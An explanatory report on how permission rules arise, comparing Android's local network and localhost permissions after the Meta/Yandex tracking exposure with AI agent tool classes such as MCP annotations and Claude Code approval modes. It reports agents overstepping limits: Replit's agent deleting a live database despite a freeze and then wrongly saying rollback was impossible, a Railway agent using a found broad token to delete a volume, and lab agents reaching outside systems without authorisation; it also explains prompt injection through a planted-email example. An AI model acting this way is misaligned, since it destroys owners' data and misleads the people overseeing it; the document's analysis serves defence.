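Google planned the ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK permission for the second quarter of 2026, according to Huang's code change *New runtime permission ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK*. The permission appeared in the second test version of Android 17 that February. Developers could not easily tell then whom it would affect, and CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 2* (2026) called Google's documentation "very muddled". In March the Android Developers Blog confirmed that Android 17 would block local network access by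 default for apps that target that version.

Apps that target older Android versions receive the new permission automatically if they have internet access. Google treated call logs similarly in 2012, but this time it describes the arrangement as temporary. The automatic grant ends for each app when the developer raises the target level.

Apps that only need to find one device can avoid the permission by using a picker that Android runs, in which the user selects a television or printer. Apps that need access to the whole network have to request the permission. The new permission belongs to the "nearby devices" group. If a user has already refused an app's requests for that group, Android resets the count of refusals so that the app can explain why it needs access and ask again. This relaxes the limit on repeated requests that Google introduced in Android 11.

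### How Meta and Yandex used the phone's own address

On 3 June 2025, researchers at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks and at universities in the Netherlands and Belgium announced that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been linking people's web browsing to their apps (IMDEA Networks, 2025). The companies did this through localhost, or the loopback address, which every computer and phone has so that its programs can send messages to each other without the messages leaving the device.

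Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridges to Self*, describe how Meta's version worked:

1. The user opened the Facebook or Instagram app and then switched to something else. The app kept running in the background and listened for messages on certain numbered channels, called ports.
2. The user visited a website that contained the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that millions of sites use to measure advertising.
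3. The Pixel stored a cookie that identified the browser on that one site, and sent it to Meta with the address of the page.
4. The Pixel also hid the cookie's value in a message that it sent to the phone's own address, using a technology designed for video calls.
5. The app picked up the message and passed the value to Meta from the user's account.

Meta then received the same value twice, once with the page and once with the account, so it could tell who had visited the page. Clearing cookies, browsing in private mode or using a VPN did not prevent this.

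Yandex's system passed data in the opposite direction, from the app to the web page. Yandex's code on the page contacted a Yandex app on the phone, such as its maps app, and the app replied with the phone's advertising ID and other identifiers. The code then sent these to Yandex.

Archived web pages show that Yandex had been doing this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. In April 2025 the researchers visited the 100,000 most popular websites with software that imitated an Android phone. When they visited from the United States, 17,368 sites used the video-call technology to contact the phone itself, and Meta was responsible for 99.2 per cent of them. On more than three-quarters of the sites with Meta's code, this happened before the visitor had agreed to anything.

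Some of the evidence had been public for years. Wu and colleagues had reported in 2019 that about 15 per cent of popular Android apps, including Yandex's, had ports open to other programs. In September 2024 web developers asked on Meta's forum why the Pixel was contacting their visitors' phones, and nobody answered. Yandex had also made its system hard to detect. Its apps waited about three days after installation before listening, whereas researchers and reviewers usually test an app for minutes or hours.

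Both companies stopped on the day of the announcement.

### Whether the planned permission would have covered it

Google's permission would not have stopped either company, because it covers the addresses of other devices on the network but not the phone's own address, localhost. Vlummens and colleagues tested this on Android 15 and 16 and state that phone permissions do not restrict access to localhost. They want a separate control for it, since users would struggle to understand a single prompt that covered both access to their printer and traffic between apps.

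Even if Google had made the permission cover localhost, Meta and Yandex would have had easy ways to get it without a new prompt. Their apps would have received it automatically while they targeted an older Android version. After that, users who had already let the app connect to Bluetooth devices would not have seen a new prompt, because Android puts both permissions in the same group.

The researchers also found that website code can use a related technique, hiding an identifier in a request for a device on the local network so that an app listening for such requests can read it. They found no company doing this. On Android 16 with the test restriction switched on, an app does need the permission to listen for these requests.

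The June 2025 announcement cannot have caused the restriction, because months earlier Google had already included it in test versions of Android 16. The researchers had told Google's Android security team privately in March, but in July, after the story had broken, Google's *Local Network Permission* still described a project about devices on the network. Android Developers gives covert tracking as the reason for the permission, and Meta and Yandex also tracked people covertly, though by another route, so it would be easy to credit the scandal.

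### The localhost permission that Google dropped

Google did begin work on localhost after the announcement. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) reported a new permission for it in the first test version of Android 17, released in February 2026. By March Google had documented the permission, USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE, in its list of changes. Two apps would be able to exchange messages over localhost only if both had declared it, and apps targeting older Android versions would again receive it automatically. The permission restricted the channel that Meta and Yandex had used and appeared eight months after they were exposed, which suggests that the exposure was one cause.

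The permission may not have protected anyone, because Android would have granted it at installation without asking the user. Meta's system would have kept working unless the Facebook app or the browser did not declare the permission. Facebook's developers had good reason to declare it, and a browser's developers might have done so too, because some websites use localhost legitimately, for example to complete a sign-in.

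By October 2026 the permission had disappeared from the list, and Google gave no reason there. Android 17 instead has a narrower rule, which Google describes as blocking localhost traffic between profiles. A profile is a separate area of the phone, such as the one an employer sets up for work apps. The rule applies to every app on Android 17, whatever its target level. According to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, the rule's purpose is to protect corporate data. The researchers had told Google in June 2025 about a leak between work and personal profiles, so their work is an indicated cause here as well.

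Traffic within one profile is unaffected, according to Bayton, a site about managing Android phones at work. Most people have only one profile, which holds both their browser and the Facebook app, so on their phones Android 17 still permits the connection that Meta used.

The protection that exists came mostly from browsers. Chrome 142, released on 28 October 2025, asks the user before a website contacts the phone itself or the local network. The prompt covers the kind of web request that Yandex used. In January 2026 it did not yet cover the video-call technology that Meta used, except as an experiment that users had to switch on. To counter Meta's method, Chrome had separately blocked the ports and announced in May 2025 that it would disable the trick for hiding the cookie. A few weeks later, before the story was public, Meta's code began switching to a variant that did not need the trick.

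iPhone users seem to have escaped. The researchers found no such traffic from Meta or Yandex when they imitated an iPhone, although their own test showed that a website could reach an app this way on iOS 18.5. They attribute the difference to Apple's limits on what apps may do in the background, rather than to the local network prompt.

### From warning to binding rule

Each date below is that of the earliest public warning about the resource. For the local network on Android, that warning was a 2023 study by Girish and others, who showed that apps could use the network to fingerprint households.

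| Resource | Warning | Exposure | Commitment | Release | Binds existing apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location while using the app, iPhone | June 2015 | November 2016 | June 2017 | September 2017 | September 2017 |
| Background location, Android | April 2015 | December 2018 | By January 2019 | September 2019 | 2021, through Google Play |
| Clipboard prompt, iPhone | 2010 | March 2020 | 2022 | September 2022 | September 2022 |
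| Local network, Android | 2023 | None before the commitment | Early 2025 | June 2026 | Not yet |
| Localhost within a profile, Android | 2019 | June 2025 | February 2026, then dropped | None | None |

The iPhone's location rule became binding a little over two years after the warning. The contacts prompt took about as long, counting from the first warnings before the Path incident. The rule for background location on Android took about six years, and the one for the iPhone's clipboard took twelve.

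Most of the delay came before the press reported each problem. After the reports, the next relevant release arrived within six to ten months for location on both systems and for the clipboard banner. Because both systems get a new version every year, that speed is weak evidence that a scandal caused a change, and Google was probably going to ship Android 10's background permission anyway. The long periods without a change after each warning are better evidence that warnings alone did not hurry Apple or Google.

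The local network is the exception, because Apple and Google both restricted access to it without waiting for a scandal. Apple's prompt came nearly six years before Google's. Android's rule will also be slow to reach existing apps, since developers can avoid it until Google Play requires them to target Android 17. If Google keeps to its yearly schedule, that will be around August 2027.

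## 2023 to 2026: how agent tools have been classed, and what incidents changed

Companies that build AI agents began sorting tools by risk early on, much as Google gave Android its protection levels before any scandal. A call to an agent tool can run freely, wait for a person's approval or be blocked. Several companies had such rules before July 2025, when an agent made by the coding service Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data behind a published app. Such incidents have still changed the rules, often by extending a control that the company already had or was testing.

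### Asking before acting

In June 2023, when OpenAI first let developers connect its models to their own functions, it advised them to ask the user before any action that affects the outside world, such as sending an e-mail or making a purchase. Later that year it let people build custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside web services, and it divided those calls into two classes. If a developer marked a call as "consequential", ChatGPT asked the user every time. For other calls, the user could choose "always allow". If the developer left a call unmarked, ChatGPT treated it as consequential unless it only fetched data.

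In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. It asked for confirmation before significant steps, such as placing an order or sending an e-mail, and gave the user control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details. On sensitive sites, such as e-mail services, the user had to watch it work. OpenAI also trained it to decline some tasks, including bank transfers. These rules resembled phone permissions, but they depended partly on the model recognising a significant step. A phone's operating system blocks an app's access to contacts until the user allows it, whether or not the app's developer thinks they are sensitive.

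### Labels that the tool's author writes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, and the client, the program that runs the agent, determines what happens when the agent calls one. In March 2025 a revision of the standard added annotations, which a server's author can use to describe how each tool behaves. They consist of a display name and four yes-or-no hints (official MCP blog, Model Context Protocol, 2026).

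| Hint | What "yes" means | Value if the author leaves it out | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Try again after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Treat the results as possibly untrustworthy |

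Suppose a server has tools for listing files, adding a note and deleting a file. Its author could label the listing tool read-only, so that a client runs it without asking the user. Adding a note changes something but destroys nothing, so a client might allow it or ask briefly. Deleting a file is destructive and should trigger a warning. The delete tool may also be labelled idempotent, because deleting the same file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but that label doesn't indicate whether the first call was a good idea.

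If the author labels nothing, the defaults put all three tools in the riskiest class, and a strict client would ask the user for approval before listing files. Many servers have no labels, though, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The larger problem is that developers label their own tools, whereas Google labels Android's built-in permissions. An MCP server's developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked when reviewing the proposal "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server.

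Under their compromise, all annotations are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. A display name is useful from any server, since the worst outcome is a bad name, but a read-only hint is useful only from a trusted server, because a client that believes a false one won't ask the user before running a tool that could do harm.

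In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed, much as Android treated installation as consent before 2015. A company has better grounds for trusting servers it runs itself, but few clients distinguish those servers from ones a user found on the internet.

By March 2026 clients most often used the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but none showed the hints in the prompt itself. The closest thing to a product built on this kind of classification was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of its users had switched on. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, while large companies want more labels than the standard has.

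#### Risk from combinations of tools

Four hints about one tool also cannot describe the risk of using several tools together. The software developer Simon Willison calls the most worrying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in an e-mail or a web page, so an agent with all three can send private data to whoever planted them. A tool that searches e-mail is fairly safe by itself, but much less safe when the agent also has a tool that posts to the web.

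Phones have a milder version of this problem, since Brightest Flashlight needed both location and internet access to share its users' positions.

Researchers have used a planted calendar entry to demonstrate the attack on agents. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. Two were drafts and the other three were at an earlier stage. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one of the five, on trust and sensitivity, because they had found gaps when using MCP in their own products. The set of hints had stayed small since March 2025, partly because the maintainers want every new one to change something a client does. Because hints don't enforce anything, the maintainers also recommend network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee.

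So the classes came before any well-known harm, but they were voluntary, and a year of warnings had not yet made them stricter.

### Approval modes in Claude Code

Coding agents need approval rules of their own because they can usually run commands on a developer's computer, and a command can do almost anything. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user choose how much to approve in advance, and its documentation describes six modes.

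| Mode | What happens when the agent calls a tool |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves the first use of each tool |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands run without a question in the working folder |
| Plan | The agent can read files and run read-only commands, but does not edit the source files |
| Auto | Background checks approve calls that match what the user asked for |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses calls that would have needed a question |
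| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without a question |

These modes apply on top of rules that users or their employers write for particular tools. In Manual mode, for example, Anthropic says that a call the mode doesn't settle is checked against a list of calls the user has already allowed. Some actions never get automatic approval in any mode. Anthropic says that writing to certain protected locations needs a person's approval unless the user has made the bypass mode available.

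Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whatever the model generates. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt or a project file influence what the agent tries to do, but "they don't change what Claude Code allows". Phones likewise leave enforcement to the operating system rather than the app. This separation mattered most at Replit, where a customer had written his prohibition as an instruction to the agent.

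Auto mode, introduced in 2026, makes the agent ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained how administrators could turn it off for their staff and said it would be off by default in the desktop app. By late 2026, according to Anthropic, new sessions used Manual mode only when nothing else set the mode. Phone makers have mostly done the opposite, adding permission prompts over time.

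Research on phones gives a reason to ask users for permission less often. Auto mode resembles the learning software that Wijesekera and colleagues proposed in 2015, but it checks tool calls against the user's request instead of predicting what the user would object to. Its safety depends on how often those checks wrongly approve a harmful call, while the safety of Manual mode depends on whether the user reads the permission prompt.

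### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit to build an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. After about nine days, Replit's agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could do this because a Replit app used a single database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Any change the agent made while developing the app reached the live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze and forbidden changes without his permission, both in a project instruction file and in eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so these instructions did not stop the agent from running a command that altered the database.

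The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he was able to recover the data, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic, and headlines repeated this. That explanation is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, since its replies were wrong about something as easy to check as the backups.

The lasting harm was modest. The records were real, but Lemkin described the project as a demo app and put his loss at about 100 hours of work, according to heise. The case became famous anyway. Its date of exposure is 18 July, when Lemkin first posted about the deletion.

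Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that his staff had worked over the weekend and "started rolling out automatic DB dev/prod separation to prevent this categorically", as quoted by NDTV. The separation gives each app one database for development and another for live use. He also promised a refund for Lemkin, an investigation, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

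According to the dates in Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), Replit announced the separate databases on 21 July, at first as a beta for new apps, and on 29 July it published a safety post that mentioned Lemkin's case. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced a clearer display of the two databases and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so it could look up features such as rollback.

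#### What the agent can do now

By late 2026 Replit had sorted the agent's access to a live database into the three classes. The agent can read the data through a read-only copy. It cannot edit the data. It can change the structure of the development database by adding or removing tables and columns, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes an update. Replit flags any that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a copy of the live database, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

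That last step is the weak point, because a user who renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when asked will lose its data. People who use Replit because they can't program may also struggle to judge a warning about database structure, as phone users struggled with "read phone state and identity". Still, the user now sees a question before the damage would happen, which Lemkin did not.

The new rule took time to reach some older apps. Under the earlier system, an app, any copies users made of it, and the published versions of each all shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

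Replit also delivered the planning mode. Real Python describes a Plan mode in which the agent drafts an ordered list of tasks before it touches any code or data. SaaStr doubted in 2025 that such a mode would amount to a true freeze, because the agent can make changes again once the user leaves the mode, and called this an unsolved problem on every such service.

#### Whether the deletion caused the split

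Press reports treated the split as a result of the deletion. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* called the deletion "the incident that prompted the shift". Masad's statement seems to support this, because he announced the rollout in the same post as the apology. On that evidence, the deletion would be the stated cause of the split.

However, Replit was probably testing the split before the deletion. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a thread on Replit's forum, the maker of a basketball game asked how to update it without damaging players' data. One member answered that Vic Kim was "currently testing dev/prod DB split" and linked to a post of hers on X where people could ask to join the test. The post's ID, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 2 July 2025. If the post was about the test,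 as the answer implies, Replit had committed to the split at least 16 days before Lemkin reported the deletion.

Customers had been asking for separate databases since at least January 2025, and some had complained that the agent wrote directly to the one they had, so the deletion did not give Replit the idea. Like the newspaper story in the invented calendar example, it may have changed how quickly the rule arrived and how many people it covered. Masad's post is good evidence for this narrower claim, since his staff worked through a weekend to start rolling out a feature that had been open only to volunteers. The deletion is therefore a stated cause of the rollout's speed.

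The documentation access and the planning mode are more closely connected to Lemkin's complaints. Masad wrote that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear" and then promised the planning mode. But planning modes were also spreading for other reasons. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* reported in the same month that Claude Code and other coding tools were getting them.

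### Railway's undoable deletes

A clearer case of cause and effect came in late April 2026. PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, kept its database on Railway, a company that hosts apps and data. An AI agent working for PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held the database, though nobody had asked it to. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated".

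The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's computer. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project or workspace, but this one gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface (API), and Railway carried out the request at once. The request also made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored all the customer's data.

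A person deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway had built this delay before the incident, and Abdelwahab had already published an explanation of how it worked. But the delay did not cover requests through the API, which the agent used and where automated scripts expected commands to take effect immediately.

Within days Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying backup deletions too. It gave the reason in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May: "We shipped this after seeing an AI agent deleting a production database". This is stronger evidence of cause than there is for Path and the iPhone's contacts prompt, because Apple never named Path. Railway might have already planned the change and presented it as a response, but then it is hard to see why it would have admitted that the gap had been open until that week.

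#### A fix that adds no question

Railway now lets owners undo a volume deletion within two days, but it did not put deletion in a stricter class. An agent with the right token can still delete a volume without approval. This fits the first step of the 2012 proposal by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, which was to grant easily reversed actions without asking. Making an action reversible can therefore protect the owner without the interruption of a prompt.

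The protection lasts only as long as the delay. An owner who is away for a long weekend may come back too late, and an agent that deletes one volume may go on to do other damage. Abdelwahab wrote that the change meant "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is fair for immediate, permanent deletion, but the change does not prevent the behaviour that led to it.

The other weakness, the broad token, remained when he wrote. He conceded that Railway's process had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose, and he promised only to look at the design again. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked what the company would change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and other users replied that they wanted tokens with narrower access. One reply also pointed out that some grace periods for deletion predated the incident.

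#### Why tool labels would not have helped

MCP's destructive hint would have made no difference to PocketOS. The agent sent its request with a general command for contacting web addresses, so there was no "delete volume" tool with a label for a client to check. Railway also runs an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, which issues short-lived tokens that cover only the projects the user picks. Abdelwahab wrote that this made it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent that can run commands and finds a broad token can bypass the server.

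An approval mode could have helped if it had stopped the command until someone approved it, but that person would have needed to notice that a long identifier in the code referred to the live database. A developer who had already approved forty harmless commands that morning might have missed that. Railway made a similar point about agents, which may not know that "production" and "staging", a copy used for testing, mean different things.

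The operator of the service that holds the data is therefore in a better position than the agent's maker to protect it. The operator knows which database is live and sees every request, whichever program sent it.

### How quickly the changes arrived

The five dates used for phones also fit Replit and Railway, though the public record of warnings is thinner.

| Date | Replit: agent can change live data | Railway: immediate deletion through the API |
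|---|---|---|
| Warning | January 2025, from customers | None found, but the website already had a delay |
| Exposure | 18 July 2025 | Late April 2026 |
| Commitment | Probably 2 July 2025 | Days after exposure |
| Release | 21 July 2025, as a beta | By 1 May 2026 |
| Binds existing users | From the following weeks; 8 June 2026 for the last shared databases | On release |

These rules took effect much faster than most phone rules. Replit and Railway run their services on their own computers, so they can change them in a week without waiting for a yearly release. Railway's change also broke very little, because scripts could keep sending the same requests, which Railway now carried out two days later. Replit's change was delayed because it had to move customers' data.

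Railway could add the delay to its API quickly because it had already written the code for its website. It did so only after an agent made a mistake and an angry customer described the mistake in public.

### Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing or training reached outside systems without authorisation. Both companies responded by halting some of their own work, a different kind of restriction from a prompt or a delay.

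Anthropic disclosed its first cases on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted its external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, often with tools, and learns from the results. The timing at least suggests that the incidents contributed to these decisions.

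OpenAI went further, announcing in August a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported. In September, after another incident on the 20th, it said that it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a finished model, so this pause was broader than the training pause that most headlines described. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the decision to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents over the summer. In both accounts, the company acted because its agents had gone where they should not have.

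OpenAI's pause was unusual for a permission system because it blocked almost every tool at once for a group of models, chosen by how capable they were. MCP's hints and Claude Code's modes instead class individual tools or calls, so that reading a file is treated differently from deleting one. Android has no real equivalent to the pause, since it does not withdraw an app's permissions because the app is too capable.

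The pause was also self-imposed, and OpenAI would decide when to end it. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held this model back before customers could use it, although the summer's incidents had already given the company reason to look for the fault.

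Neither pause gave any say to the organisations whose systems the agents had reached. The people listed in a Path user's address book had no say either. Replit's customer could choose a planning mode, and Railway's customers got two days to undo a deletion, but an outside organisation can only rely on its own security and on the laboratory's decision to keep its agents contained.

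## Whether agent tool classes will be set only after harm

Replit and Railway each tightened their rules within days of a deletion. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had let developers label tools "destructive" months before either deletion happened. Whether companies set tool classes only after harm therefore depends on whether "set" means sorting tools into classes or enforcing those classes. Sorting takes a company little work, but enforcement makes the agent stop and wait, which slows customers down and may send some of them to a competitor with a looser product. Companies therefore have much more reason to delay enforcement than sorting.

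### Why a company might wait for an incident

An agent is most useful on the first day if it can reach everything. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, launched with limited security controls and has settings that are "permissive by default", according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA advises organisations to tighten the settings and to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data. Most people probably won't do that. Few GitHub users had switched on its read-only mode for agents, which suggests that a company imposing such a limit would take away access that most users want, though some may never have found the setting.

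Prompts also use up attention. IMDA warns that people who approve an agent's actions all day develop alert fatigue, and that they come to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. It suggests recording how often approvers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide, since very few rejections or very quick answers may mean that nobody is really checking. GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital government services, let developers run its coding assistants in a sandbox partly to reduce the number of requests they saw. An extra prompt can therefore make the existing ones less effective, and a company that can't point to any harm will struggle to justify adding one.

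Companies have also released agents with access to mailboxes and the web, knowing that the agents were open to prompt injection. In such an attack, someone plants hostile instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", the large language models that agents run on. A known weakness can go unfixed for a long time. On the iPhone, twelve years passed between the first complaint about the clipboard and the permission prompt.

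Political scientists call the kind of event that ends such a wait a focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes these events as sudden, rare and harmful, and able to reveal policy failures and open a "window of opportunity" for change. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues people in the relevant policy field paid the most attention to.

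The "most" applies to attention, and Birkland claims less about changes to the rules. *After Disaster* analyses earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and explains why some of them led to new policy. *Lessons of Disaster* questions the assumption that governments that pay attention to a disaster go on to act on its lessons. The flashlight case fits this pattern, since nobody can trace a new Android rule to it.

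Birkland's work is about governments, while most rules for agents come from companies, which can act faster and can lose customers. But his finding that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event probably applies to agents too, and groups have already taken positions on them. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the US government that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told the same consultation that its concerns "are not speculative" and that it had analysed real incidents involving agents.

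A history built from scandals also makes harm seem more necessary for restrictions than it is, because a restriction that prevents a scandal, such as Apple's limit on access to the iPhone's call log, gets no press coverage.

### What governments had written by mid-2026

Singapore has gone furthest in specifying which actions need approval. The first version of IMDA's framework, published in January 2026, advised organisations to require a person's approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggested approval when an agent acts unusually, such as by opening a database unrelated to its work, and let users set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

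IMDA justified these checkpoints by properties of the action, such as how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. One of its examples of harm, an agent deleting a production codebase, resembles what had happened at Replit six months earlier, but IMDA did not cite a specific case for that example. At most, this is evidence that the checkpoints came after the incident, not that the incident led to them.

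The May 2026 version drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. For example, IMDA added that a change may be hard to reverse if it sets off other obligations, as when an agent agrees to a sale. This suggests that classes can develop through feedback from companies that use agents and notice where the categories fit badly, as well as through foresight or scandal.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly gathered opinions. It held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agent tools because, according to NIST, nobody had attempted a comprehensive taxonomy. Participants proposed several ways to organise one, including by what a tool does. NIST hoped that a shared vocabulary would help developers explain their tools to each other and let users report flaws and incidents by category of tool. The categories would therefore exist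 first, and reports of incidents would then show which ones needed more care.

In January 2026 NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) opened the consultation that CCIA and the Future of Life Institute answered. Anthropic (2026) also replied, and called the questions urgent. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the filings and found that the most repeated requests included human oversight that varies with risk and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

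Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May 2026. In its announcement, CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, warned that agents could gain more access than their owners intended. The guidance sorts risks into five areas, which TechInformed lists as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies were almost certainly working on the guidance before the PocketOS deletion at Railway, because it came out within days of that incident and six agencies could hardly have written and agreed it in that time.

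None of this guidance binds companies the way Android's rules bind phone makers. It shows that officials could sort agent actions by risk without waiting for a disaster in each category, but companies may not enforce those categories.

### Many makers and an open set of tools

Google labels Android's built-in permissions for every maker's phones. No company can do the same for agents. A model may come from one developer, the platform from another and the tools from dozens more, while the organisation that deploys the agent makes its own choices. Each of them can restrict only its own part.

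Lessons from one company's accident therefore don't spread easily to others. Replit began separating its customers' test and live databases in July 2025. Nine months later an agent deleted a live database at Railway, which Replit's change did not cover. If every company has to learn from its own accident, the same kind of harm may happen at one company after another before each adopts a rule. But with many makers, some will be strict early. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, requires approval by default before its coding agent, CodeBuddy, makes a network request.

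Android's list of permissions is also short enough for people to label by hand. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* cites Zapier, a service that connects apps and advertises a catalogue of 30,000 tools. That is too many to review one at a time, or to wait for an incident with each. Any scheme for so many tools has to sort them by general properties, such as whether they change data, or allow only the tools on an approved list.

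When GovTech introduced two coding assistants in October 2025, it barred them from using MCP servers. In the next phase it planned to let developers use approved servers, starting with that of the design service Figma. This approved list works much like Android's allowlist for call logs, except that GovTech set it up in advance rather than after a scandal. It is harder to see how a list could help with agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Their single tool can do anything a person could do there, so putting it in one class gives very little information about what the agent might do.

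### The same tool with different arguments

An Android app with permission to read contacts can do much the same thing each time it uses that permission. But the risk of a coding agent's tool for running commands depends on the command the agent passes to it, since the same tool can list the files in a folder or erase them.

Tencent's rules for CodeBuddy, which IMDA describes, deal with this by combining classes for tools with checks on individual calls:

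- Reading files and listing folders needs no approval.
- Approval to edit files lasts for one session.
- Approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project.
- For MCP tools, the user or organisation sets rules to allow, ask or deny, and CodeBuddy also checks a newly connected server before its first use.

CodeBuddy also checks for suspicious commands even among those the user has already allowed. Suppose a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. For complicated commands, it adds a plain-language explanation.

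The sample explanation shows how hard these judgements are. The command makes a full, compressed backup of a database, and the explanation reassures the user that this is "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it leaves a complete copy of the data in a file, which matters a great deal if the agent can send files elsewhere. A user who worries about deletion should approve it, but one who worries about theft might want to know what else the agent can do.

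### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Rule of Two on 31 October 2025 to deal with risks that come from what an agent can do in total. It took the idea partly from Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and partly from a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. The rule concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
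- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Willison's third element was a way to send information out, while Meta's C also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox's private contents to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot reads strangers' messages (A), can see the whole inbox (B) and can send mail (C). Removing any one of the three stops it. Email-Bot could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real mail, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

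The same choice leads to different kinds of agents. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's private details keeps A and B, so it must ask before it books or pays for anything. A research assistant that browses freely keeps A and C, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. An agent that writes code and changes a company's live systems keeps B and C, so it reads only material from sources the company trusts. An agent can also switch during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

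The rule offers a way to class combinations of tools before anyone has tried them or been harmed by them. Suppose each tool has three yes-or-no labels, one for each property. The session has a property if any of its tools has it, so the client only needs to combine the labels. An agent with 20 tools needs 60 labels, and nobody has to study the more than a million combinations those tools can form.

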